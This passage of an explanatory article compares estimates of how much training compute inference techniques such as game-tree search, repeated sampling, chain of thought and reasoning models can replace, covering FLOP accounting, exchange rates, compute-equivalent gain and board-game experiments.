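# How much training compute can inference techniques replace? Estimates compared across techniques

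## Training compute, inference compute and the attempts to compare them

An AI system uses computing power, or "compute", for training and for inference. During training, a computer processes a large body of text (or, for a game-playing program, many games) and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts well. The developer pays for this once. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer or a move in a game, and somebody pays for that every time.

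Training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other, within limits. A developer who wants a higher score on a mathematics test can train a larger model or let a smaller one work longer on each problem. Since 2021, several researchers have tried to estimate how much of one replaces how much of the other, using a single scale for techniques that otherwise have little in common, from search in board games to reasoning written out in words.

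### Counting the operations

Training compute and inference compute are both measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. The totals get very large, so people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), which are factors of ten. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3, 1.5 OOM is about 32, and two OOM is 100.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the method that nearly everyone still uses to count compute. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so this forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works back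 through the network from the model's prediction to find out how to change each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because it computes derivatives for both the parameters and the intermediate values. Training therefore takes about 2N + 4N = 6N FLOP per token, and a training run on D tokens takes about 6ND.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, worked this out for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year. It has 174.6 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens:

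- Training: 6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need ten years.
- One generated token: 2 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which people often round down to 3 × 10¹¹.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, and generating one token with it takes about 2N. Training therefore uses about as much compute as generating 3D tokens, regardless of the model's size. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training used about as much compute as generating 900 billion tokens with it.

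The formula omits attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. The compute this takes grows with the length of the text. In the architecture that Kaplan and colleagues studied, the ratio of the omitted compute to 2N is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. For a model 8,000 numbers wide, the omitted compute is about a tenth of 2N at 10,000 tokens and equals 2N at 96,000. The omission hardly mattered for the short texts of 2020, but 2N per token can noticeably undercount the compute used by models that write very long chains of reasoning before they answer.

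In some newer designs, N differs from the total parameter count. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any one token, so *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active ones. For Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, N is 13 billion. Other models pass each token through the same layers several times, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) counts those layers once per pass. With these adjustments, 2N and 6N are still the usual approximations.

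### One answer and all the answers

The meaning of "one inference" varies. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report from the research group Epoch AI, gives a figure of 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for GPT-3, which covers a single token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes a thousand times as much, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Using a hundred times that amount on one hard question would still take only about a ten-millionth of the compute used to train the model.

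Over a model's whole life, inference can take more compute than training. Villalobos and Atkinson imagine 300 million users who each send one query a day, at 1,000 tokens a query, which comes to 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model of GPT-3's size on the optimal amount of data takes 3.5 trillion tokens. Each of those takes three times as much compute as a generated token, so training takes only about a tenth as much compute as the year's inference.

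Anthropic may have spent three to seven times as much on serving its models in 2025 as on the final training runs that produced them. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts the company's spending for that year at $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on inference. The ratio assumes that final runs took between 10% and 23% of Anthropic's research and training compute, as Epoch AI estimates they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

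Nearly all the estimates of how far inference can replace training concern one answer or one move. They describe what is technically possible, but whether it is worth doing depends on how many answers the developer expects to supply. A tenfold increase in the cost of each answer is well worth paying for a laboratory with one important problem, but would probably be ruinous for a free chatbot. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), points out that a developer can spread a training bill over more customers, but pays for extra inference again at each use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so the burden may not last long.

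An exchange rate in FLOP is only a first step towards a price. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each inference operation apparently achieved more at the end of that year than at the beginning.

### The techniques

Most of the techniques raise inference compute. The oldest of these is tree search in games. A program such as AlphaZero, which learns a game by playing against itself, uses a neural network to rate moves and positions. Before each move, the program explores continuations and runs the network at each position it visits. The user can set the number of positions after training, and the compute per move rises in proportion to that number.

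Repeated sampling is a cruder technique, in which the user draws many answers to the same problem from a language model and keeps one. Drawing a hundred samples takes a hundred times as much compute as drawing one. Someone or something, usually called a verifier, then has to recognise the right answer. A computer can run a program against tests or check a formal proof with very little compute, but most other answers are harder to judge. The verifier may be another model, which adds its own inference compute.

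In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, which raises inference compute because it generates more tokens. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate the increase at about tenfold. Tree of Thoughts combines chain of thought with search, so the model proposes several next steps, rates them, and follows up the promising ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this raises inference compute about a hundredfold.

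Reasoning models came later, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Their developers train them, largely by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), to make good use of long chains of thought. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates that the early ones probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were built from. Their inference compute rose by a larger proportion, because they write far more tokens per answer.

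Overtraining and pruning go the other way. They lower inference compute and raise training compute. Overtraining starts from the fact that a fixed training budget can go on a bigger model or on more data. The split that gives the best predictions, known as compute-optimal, is about 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A developer who expects many users may choose a smaller model and feed it much more than that, because each answer then costs less. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives Llama-2-7B as an example, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. That is nearly 290 tokens per parameter, or about 14 times the compute-optimal ratio. (The paper calls it 290 times the ratio, which looks like a slip.)

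Developers have since trained models on far more tokens per parameter. Qwen3-8B saw 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. *UberWeb* puts its training compute at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times GPT-3's, yet at 2N FLOP per token, generating a token takes about a twentieth of the compute that GPT-3 needs. This makes a rule of thumb in Villalobos and Atkinson, that a single inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute, out of date. The rule is off by less than a factor of two for GPT-3 but by a factor of about 80 for Qwen3-8B.

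Pruning also gives a smaller model, but by cutting down a large one. The developer trains the model, deletes the parameters closest to zero, and retrains the rest, often for many rounds. Each round uses more training compute but reduces the compute needed for every later answer.

### The attempts at a common scale

Estimates of how much training compute inference can replace are useful for two reasons. First, they help show what a small or old model can be made to do. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that extra inference could in some cases match the effect of 100 times more training compute, which they considered roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, an AI company can use a stronger system internally than it could afford to sell, and people who test models for dangerous abilities can get an early look at the next generation. Second, some laws and proposals use training compute to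 decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that, with 10,000 times the usual inference, performs like one trained with 10²⁷. If that were generally possible, a limit on training compute would not constrain capability very well.

The first measurement of how training compute trades off against inference compute was a by-product of Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play the board game Hex, to test whether experiments on small boards predict how much compute a program needs on large ones. He also varied the amount of search after training, and found that for each tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about 15 times less compute during play to reach the same strength. This surprised him, because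 he had expected compute during play to be much "cheaper" than training compute. His explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

Villalobos and Atkinson then examined how much compute developers of AI in general can move between training and inference without changing performance. They fitted curves to data on overtraining, pruning, search in Hex and repeated sampling, but discussed chain of thought without a fitted curve because they could not find enough data. Their rule of thumb was that each technique saves about 1 OOM of compute in either training or inference in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM in the other. The exception was tasks whose solutions are easy to verify, where they thought it possible to save 3 OOM of training compute by using 6 OOM more for inference. They had little confidence in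 this estimate because it extended a curve far beyond its data.

Under the rule, a technique saves either training compute or inference compute, and overtraining and pruning can save only inference compute. They don't help someone who has a small training budget get the performance that a large one would allow. The pruning data came from image models and the search data from one board game, so "1 OOM for somewhat more than 1" is a judgement based on a few dissimilar curves rather than a measured constant.

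Later the same year, Davidson and colleagues studied improvements that developers add after the main training, including tool access and extra training on selected data as well as chain of thought and sampling. They estimated the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same gain, and called it the compute-equivalent gain. It was more than 5 for most of the improvements and more than 20 for some. They ran no experiments of their own and did not put much weight on any single figure. Many of these improvements barely change the compute needed to produce an answer, so a large compute-equivalent gain does not necessarily mean that inference compute has replaced training compute.

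In August 2025, Ho and Berg, also at Epoch AI, applied the same measure to reasoning models. Their central estimate was that GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model, would have needed about ten times as much compute in its initial training to match o1, with individual estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. In October, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the reinforcement learning that produces such models with letting them think for longer. From OpenAI's published charts, he concluded that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. He relied on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson to put ordinary training on the same scale, so that part of his comparison depends on their earlier estimates.

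The most recent attempt revisited the 2023 rule with data from current models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined whether extra inference makes limits on training compute useless, using public benchmark results for models with known or estimated training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, he reports that saving 1 OOM of training requires about 1.4 OOM more inference, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. His token counts suggest a figure nearer 1.2 OOM. Models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach the reference score, while models trained with around 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. Both figures fit the 2023 rule, which was only approximate. He also found that scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, which limits how much training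 compute a developer can replace with inference.

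## Exchange rate, span and compute-equivalent gain

Ruiloba Portilla reported both an exchange rate and the limit of the range over which it holds. A technique can have a good rate over a very short range or a poor rate over a long one, so the two need separate definitions, though both come from the same graph.

An equal-performance curve joins all the combinations of training compute and inference compute per answer that give the same score on a particular test, say 70%. Training compute is on the horizontal axis and inference compute is on the vertical axis, with each unit of length standing for one OOM. The **exchange rate** is the steepness of the curve, or the OOM of inference compute needed to save one OOM of training compute. The **span** is the number of OOM that the useful part of the curve covers, with a separate value for each axis.

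In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model that scores 70%, trains a series of others with less training compute, and runs each one for as long as it needs to reach the same score.

| Training compute saved (OOM) | Extra inference compute per answer (OOM) | Exchange rate over the last half OOM saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
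| 2 | 6.75 | 8 |

Cutting training compute by the first half an order of magnitude (OOM) requires half an OOM more inference compute. Cutting it by the last half OOM requires four OOMs more, so the developer would have to multiply inference compute by 10,000 to reduce training compute by a factor of about three. That trade is still possible, but hardly anyone would want to make it.

Villalobos and Atkinson therefore end the span where the marginal rate gets worse than 6 to 1. In the example, the span then covers 1.5 OOM of training compute and 2.75 OOM of inference compute. The average rate over that span is 1.8, although the marginal rate rises from 1 to 3. Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 1.4 is also an average, over about one OOM of training compute.

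### What the cut-off does

The 6-to-1 limit has to apply in both directions, since a developer can also use too much extra training compute to save a little inference compute. Overtraining is a good test case because its curve follows from a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a language model's loss (its prediction error) is roughly E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. This is often called the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained with it.

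Suppose a developer shrinks a model slightly and adds enough data to keep the loss the same. Let r be the OOM of extra data needed per OOM of shrinkage. Training compute is 6ND, so it rises by r − 1 OOM for each OOM of shrinkage. At the compute-optimal split r is 1, so the first small reduction in size requires almost no extra training compute. As the model gets smaller, r grows. The limit of 1 OOM of training for 6 OOM of inference falls at r = 7/6, and the limit of 6 OOM of training for 1 OOM of inference falls at r = 7. Between those two points the model shrinks by 0.7 OOM and training compute grows by 1.2 OOM, which are the spans that Villalobos and Atkinson give for overtraining.

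The limit of 6 to 1 is a convention, and a technique's reported span, such as "about 1 OOM", depends partly on it. With a limit of 3 to 1, the same formula gives 0.6 OOM of training compute for 0.5 OOM of inference compute. With 10 to 1, it gives 1.8 OOM for 0.8 OOM.

The number six has an economic meaning. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out how a developer should divide compute between training a model and all the inference the model will ever do. At an exchange rate of 2 to 1, a developer who splits a budget of 300 zettaFLOP (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ FLOP) evenly can raise training by 0.1 OOM and lower inference by 0.2 OOM. Performance stays the same and the total falls to about 283. If the developer had started with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change would have raised the total to 315. The 200/100 split uses the least compute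 for its level of performance. In general, the ratio of training to lifetime inference that minimizes total compute equals the exchange rate at that point of the curve. Only the local rate matters, so the trade doesn't have to hold over a long range.

A developer who minimises total compute and ends up at the 6-to-1 point therefore uses six times as much compute for training as for answers. At the opposite limit, the ratio is reversed. The span covers developers whose compute for training and compute for answers are within a factor of six of each other.

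### Contours, frontiers and three shapes

Some combinations on an equal-performance curve waste compute. A huge model trained on far too little data may score the same 70% as a smaller model trained on enough, while using more compute both in training and per answer. The whole curve, including these wasteful combinations, is called a contour line. The efficient frontier (or Pareto frontier) is the part of it where lowering one kind of compute requires raising the other. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted their formulas to whole contours, because the wasteful points are also data, but they used only the frontiers to describe the trade-off. Exchange rate and span both refer to the frontier.

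They found frontiers of three shapes. Overtraining is the simplest case. If a developer holds either kind of compute fixed and adds more of the other, performance eventually stops improving, so the frontier is roughly an L with a rounded corner. The usable corner is equally long at every level of performance because the 0.7 and 1.2 OOM derived above don't depend on the target loss. Villalobos and Atkinson expect this shape when models are still far from perfect on a task, and suggest describing it with a constant-elasticity function, which economists use for inputs that partly replace one another.

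The span shrinks as performance approaches the maximum score on a test. In Hex, it falls to zero as play becomes perfect, at which point a single combination of training and inference compute uses the least of both. Villalobos and Atkinson say the same happens for programming problems with a limited number of submissions. This seems inconsistent with their own low-confidence estimate that the span for such problems does not change with scale.

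The remaining shape does not saturate. When a program may try a coding problem any number of times and a computer checks each attempt, more training or inference compute always seems to help. The span grows by about 0.75 OOM on both axes for each additional OOM of training. The 3-for-6 estimate for easily verified tasks comes from this shape, which has the weakest support of the three because unlimited attempts at coding are its only plausible example, and results on an easier mathematics benchmark leveled off. Ruiloba Portilla's 2026 data form rough L-shapes, though the curves also shift as newer models appear.

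A technique's span can therefore safely be given as a single figure only for the first shape. For the other two, the figure should be stated with a performance level.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Drawing an equal-performance curve takes many models, each run at many settings. Few papers about a new technique have anything like that, but most of them compare one or two models with and without it. Davidson and colleagues designed the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) so that they could use such results. It takes four steps:

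1. Measure the score p of a model without the technique, trained compute-optimally with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a compute-optimal model would reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

The third step is difficult because published papers usually test only a few model sizes. Toolformer, a typical case, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and GPT-3's took about 20 times as much, yet Toolformer beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. A plain model would evidently need more than GPT-3's training compute to match it. Without a bigger plain model to compare, there is no way to tell how much more, so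 Davidson and colleagues put the CEG at "more than 20". Most of their figures are lower bounds for this reason.

When the larger plain model scored slightly higher, they treated the ratio as a rough point estimate instead. When a paper had plain models of at least three sizes, they could fit a curve of score against training compute and read C′ off the curve.

These bounds hold only if the larger model used its training compute efficiently, and many of the large models of 2020 to 2022 did not. Davidson and colleagues say this inefficiency led them to overestimate the CEG of chain of thought, which they based on Google's PaLM models. They also note that two of their 13 estimates, including Toolformer's, compare models from different families, so the models differ in more than compute.

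A CEG also depends on the scale at which it is measured. Davidson and colleagues estimate how much more compute a plain model would need to match an improved one. Estimating how much less compute an improved model needs to match a plain one gives a different answer if the technique helps large models more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the CEG as a function of scale, f(C), where training with the new method and compute C/f(C) matches training with the old method and compute C. They trained small models of two designs, the Transformer that current language models use and the older LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a lenient performance threshold and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gave a figure of about 77.

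The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute. The CEG of that series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same models have a constant CEG of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

### From gain to exchange rate

The CEG counts only training compute, so Davidson and colleagues list inference compute in a separate column, as a multiple of what an answer takes without the technique. Toolformer has a CEG above 20 and needs no extra inference. Generating 100 candidate solutions and having a verifier pick the best has a similar CEG, above 26, but multiplies inference compute by 200.

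To put a technique that uses extra inference on the exchange-rate scale, divide the OOM of extra inference by the OOM of training compute that it stands in for:

exchange rate ≈ log(inference multiplier) / log(CEG)

The table below applies this to four techniques. The first two columns of figures come from Davidson and colleagues. They did not publish the rates, which are calculated here from their figures. LATS is an agent, a program that lets a language model take actions such as testing its own code. AlphaCode is DeepMind's system for programming contests.

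| Technique | CEG | Inference multiplier | Rate, against the same small model | Rate, against the larger model it matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | above 9 | 10 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| AlphaCode, 1,000 times as many samples | above 100 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Verification of 100 candidates | above 26 | 200 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| LATS agent | above 10 | 80 | 1.9 | about 1.4 |

Each CEG is a lower bound, so each rate is an upper limit. If verification's CEG were actually 100, its rate in the first rate column would be 1.15 instead of 1.6. The rates are averages over a whole jump, so they can't show whether the last part of the jump was worthwhile.

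The two rate columns differ because the inference multipliers use the small model as their baseline. A given score can be reached with the small model and the technique or with the large model alone, and the large model uses more compute per token. PaLM with 62 billion parameters and chain of thought beat PaLM with 540 billion parameters and no chain of thought. The smaller model wrote up to ten times as much text, but each token took about a ninth of the compute, so the two answers took nearly the same amount. By the strict definition of an exchange rate, which compares two ways of getting equal performance, chain of thought saved an OOM of training compute with almost no extra inference compute. The entry for LATS is a guess, since OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It assumes that size grew with the square root of training compute, as compute-optimal training roughly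 implies.

Undertraining has the opposite effect. PaLM-540B was trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter, where about 20 would have been optimal. According to the Chinchilla law, a well-planned training run could have reached the same loss with about a quarter of the compute. Applying this correction to both PaLM models cuts the CEG of chain of thought from 9 to about 3 and raises its rate in the first column from 1.05 to about 2. The two GPT-3 models behind the verification figure were also undertrained, and correcting for this cuts the CEG from 26 to about 9 and raises the rate from 1.6 to 2.4. The correction is rough, because loss is an imperfect guide to scores on mathematics problems, but it means that the "upper limit" holds only for models that were trained well.

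Davidson and colleagues ran their own check in an appendix, using newer models that were probably closer to compute-optimal. On seven benchmarks, mostly less mathematical ones, the CEG of chain of thought was only 1.2 to 2. If chain of thought still takes ten times the inference compute, the first-column rate ranges from 3.3 to 12.6, and four of the seven benchmarks fall outside the 6-to-1 limit. The rate varies much more between sets of models and tasks than between the techniques in the table, so the table shouldn't be used to rank the techniques.

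### Where the measure breaks down

Some techniques let a model do things that no amount of training compute would let a bare language model do, such as browse the web or run code. In these cases there is no C′, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the CEG as undefined. Davidson and colleagues agree that the number would be meaningless, and they declined to give one for many of the agents they surveyed. They suggest comparing agents with each other instead, but in 2023 there was little data for that.

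CEG estimates become unreliable well before this extreme. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, then the log of the CEG is the technique's gain in points divided by the slope, which is the number of points that one more OOM of training would add. Any error in the slope therefore affects the exponent. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (about an OOM of training compute) was worth 15 points. The CEG is then 10^(39/15), or about 400. If that step had been worth 10 points, the CEG would have been about 8,000. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because they had only two data points for the slope.

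The same method gave a CEG of 1,200,000 for Minerva on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, and here it also took a majority vote over many answers. The same combination had a CEG of 6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and attributed this to the straight-line fit. A very high CEG can mean that the technique is excellent or that the plain models were barely improving. Converting the MATH figure would give a very favourable exchange rate of about 0.3, but this is probably mostly an artefact.

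A CEG estimate can also be far too low. On a set of algebra questions called Aqua, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than ten points. But without it, the larger of the two models scored worse than the smaller one, and the fit gave chain of thought a CEG of 0.05, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute. Davidson and colleagues describe this estimate as meaningless.

A technique's CEG can differ greatly between benchmarks. Toolformer's is above 20 for factual questions but about 1 for translation, where it showed no significant improvement despite having a translation tool. Training compute tends to help with nearly everything, so a CEG of 20 on one test is much less useful than 20 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues make this point and add that researchers may choose benchmarks on which their own technique does well. Gains from reasoning also vary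 by benchmark. For the same version of Claude, Ho and Berg found a CEG four times as high on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond, and about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Exchange rates and spans are also specific to a benchmark, because each benchmark has its own equal-performance curves, but this is easier to forget with the CEG because "20 times the training compute" sounds like a property of the model.

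The training run that a CEG implies may also be impossible to carry out. Ho and Berg concede that when the CEG is very large, the run could be "a purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text for it. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That is enough for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that point, developers could still enlarge the model without adding data, but this would be worth at most about 2 OOM more before performance levelled off.

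Whether a given CEG corresponds to a feasible training run depends on the starting model. A CEG of 1,000 on GPT-3 implies about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run in Epoch AI's records as of mid-2026. A CEG of 100 on a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 implies a run that would use up all the available text. Synthetic data might extend the limit, but Ho and Berg expect that it would also change how performance scales, in which case the fitted curve would no longer apply.

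This objection has less force against exchange rates, which can compare a small model using extra inference with an existing large model without it, so there is no need to estimate the results of a hypothetical larger training run. But the comparison can only reach as high as the best plain model that someone has trained.

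## Search in board games

Board games are a good place to compare small models that use extra inference with larger ones that don't. The networks can be small enough for one researcher to train hundreds of them. On a small board the best networks play perfectly, so the comparison covers the whole range of skill without relying on a hypothetical larger model.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero as a single algorithm that could learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth trying, and a value that estimates how the game will end.

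A program could simply play the most probable move. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search instead, building up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves down the tree. At each position, take the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions examined so far beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it.
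2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, run the network on it once and add it as a new node.
3. Go back up the path, add one to N for each move on it, and include the new value in each Q.

Early on, the bonus steers the search towards moves that the network rates highly. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, and the program then keeps visiting a move only if the positions that follow it look good. After a set number of rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits.

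Each round of search runs the network once, so a 500-node search takes about 500 times as much compute as the raw network, which is equivalent to a one-node search. Nodes are a poor unit for comparing different programs, though. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish, a conventional engine, examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

The program also searches during training. It plays games against itself, searching before every move, and then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts and its values closer to the games' final results. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. Much of the training compute therefore goes into search, and the network's parameters store the results, so even a player that looks at a single node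 depends on millions of earlier searches.

### Jones's experiment

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because the rules are simple and the board can be any size. A program called MoHex also plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gave him a fixed standard for comparison.

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Their networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Every model searched 64 nodes per move during training. Jones saved 2,800 copies along the way and had every pair on the same board size play 1,024 games. He converted the results to Elo ratings, in which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. He set perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

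On every board, strength followed an S-shaped curve. The weakest models played at random however they spent their compute, the strongest played perfectly, and in between, each OOM of training compute added about 500 Elo. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that the same would happen in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. In that game, ten times the compute would give odds of ten to one, or 400 Elo per OOM, which is not far from 500. He says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

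Each step up in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold, which compounds to a factor of about 100,000 between the smallest and largest boards.

Jones measured the exchange between training and inference by letting models trained on the 9×9 board search between 1 and 512 nodes. Training compute could be increased 10 times in exchange for 15 times less compute per move, until the search was down to a single node and could not be reduced further. A factor of 15 is 1.18 OOM, so each OOM of training compute replaces about 1.2 OOM of inference compute.

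This rate compares ratios, but the absolute amounts of training and search compute are very different. Jones found that a network with 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board, and he counts one run of it as about 500,000 FLOP. If a developer cuts the training of such a network from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁵ FLOP and raises the search from 30 nodes to 450, the program saves 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in training and uses about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP more for each move. It would have to make over 40 million moves before the extra search used up the saving.

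Jones's explanation, that search works on one position while training has to cover all positions, accounts for this gap in absolute amounts. It doesn't predict the factor of 15, since it would fit a factor of 3 or 100 equally well.

The experiment also provides more evidence about reducing search than about increasing it, because its range of 1 to 512 nodes extends 1.8 OOM below the 64 nodes used in training but only 0.9 OOM above.

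### Why the rate changes with strength

Villalobos and Atkinson, at Epoch AI, replicated and extended Jones's Hex results and found that a single rate hides a large change. They fitted the formula

Elo = E + S₁(log C) + S₂(log M)

where C is training compute, M is the number of nodes searched, E is a constant, and S₁ and S₂ are S-shaped curves. They used only models built to one recipe for growing the network, so as to isolate the effect of search. Jones had taken the cheapest combination from all his network sizes, so his figure mixes the choice of network with the amount of search. (The two effects can also be added together, which is a separate question.)

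For weak players, replacing 1 OOM of training compute took slightly more than 1.6 OOM of inference compute. For strong players, 1.1 OOM of inference replaced 1.6 OOM of training, or about 0.7 OOM of inference per OOM of training. At perfect play, extra inference compute replaced no training compute. Jones's estimate of 1.2 lies between the rates for weak and strong players.

The shape of the curves explains these results. Suppose that, in the steep middle part, an order of magnitude (OOM) of training is worth 500 Elo and an OOM of nodes is worth 250 (invented figures, chosen to come out near the fitted ones). A program with a tenth of the training loses 500 points and needs 100 times as many nodes to make up the difference. If its network is also 2.5 times smaller, each node takes 40% as much compute, so compute per move rises by a factor of 40, or 1.6 OOM.

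Near the top of the Elo range, gains from training level off before gains from search. Villalobos and Atkinson found that enlarging the model is not enough to get past about −500 Elo, and that further progress requires searching more nodes. If an OOM of training adds only 250 points in this range, searching ten times as many nodes makes up for training with one OOM less compute. Because the network is also smaller, compute per move rises by a factor of 4, or 0.6 OOM. Search becomes the better use of compute here mainly because additional training yields less.

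Perfect play requires both curves to be at their maximum. Searching more nodes can't make up for slightly less training, because extra nodes no longer improve play.

How soon the exchange between training and inference compute shrinks depends on the game. In Hex, the gap between random and perfect play grows by about 500 Elo with each increase in board size, so a program on a larger board can improve more before the exchange shrinks. Nobody knows how strong perfect play would be in chess or Go.

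### Go and chess

The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. Playing the network's most probable move, without search, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, about 90 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185.

This gain of 2,130 Elo took roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times as much compute per move, so search added about 500 Elo per OOM. The compute estimate is based on an earlier version, which Silver and colleagues report searched 1,600 nodes in 0.4 seconds. That would be 20,000 in five seconds, but the final network was twice as deep and presumably slower. Calculating an exchange rate also requires knowing how much the raw network gains from an OOM of training, which can't be worked out from two ratings. Using Jones's 500 Elo per OOM would give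 a rate close to 1, but he measured that slope on players that searched 64 nodes, on a board with less than a quarter as many points.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program, each with and without search.

| Elo in the tournament | Most probable move | Move leading to the best-rated position | Search of 400 rounds |
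| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In chess, increasing the number of network runs from one to 400 added 693 rating points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela, or roughly 270 and 220 per order of magnitude. These gains are about half the figure for Go. Part of the difference may come from the rating scale, because strong chess players draw so often that their ratings bunch together. An exchange rate between training and inference compute would avoid this problem, because it compares players of equal strength, regardless of the units used to measure it.

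The same team trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without search. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was 2,299, so chess ratings from different pools of opponents are not comparable. There are two problems with treating this result as a case of training replacing search entirely.

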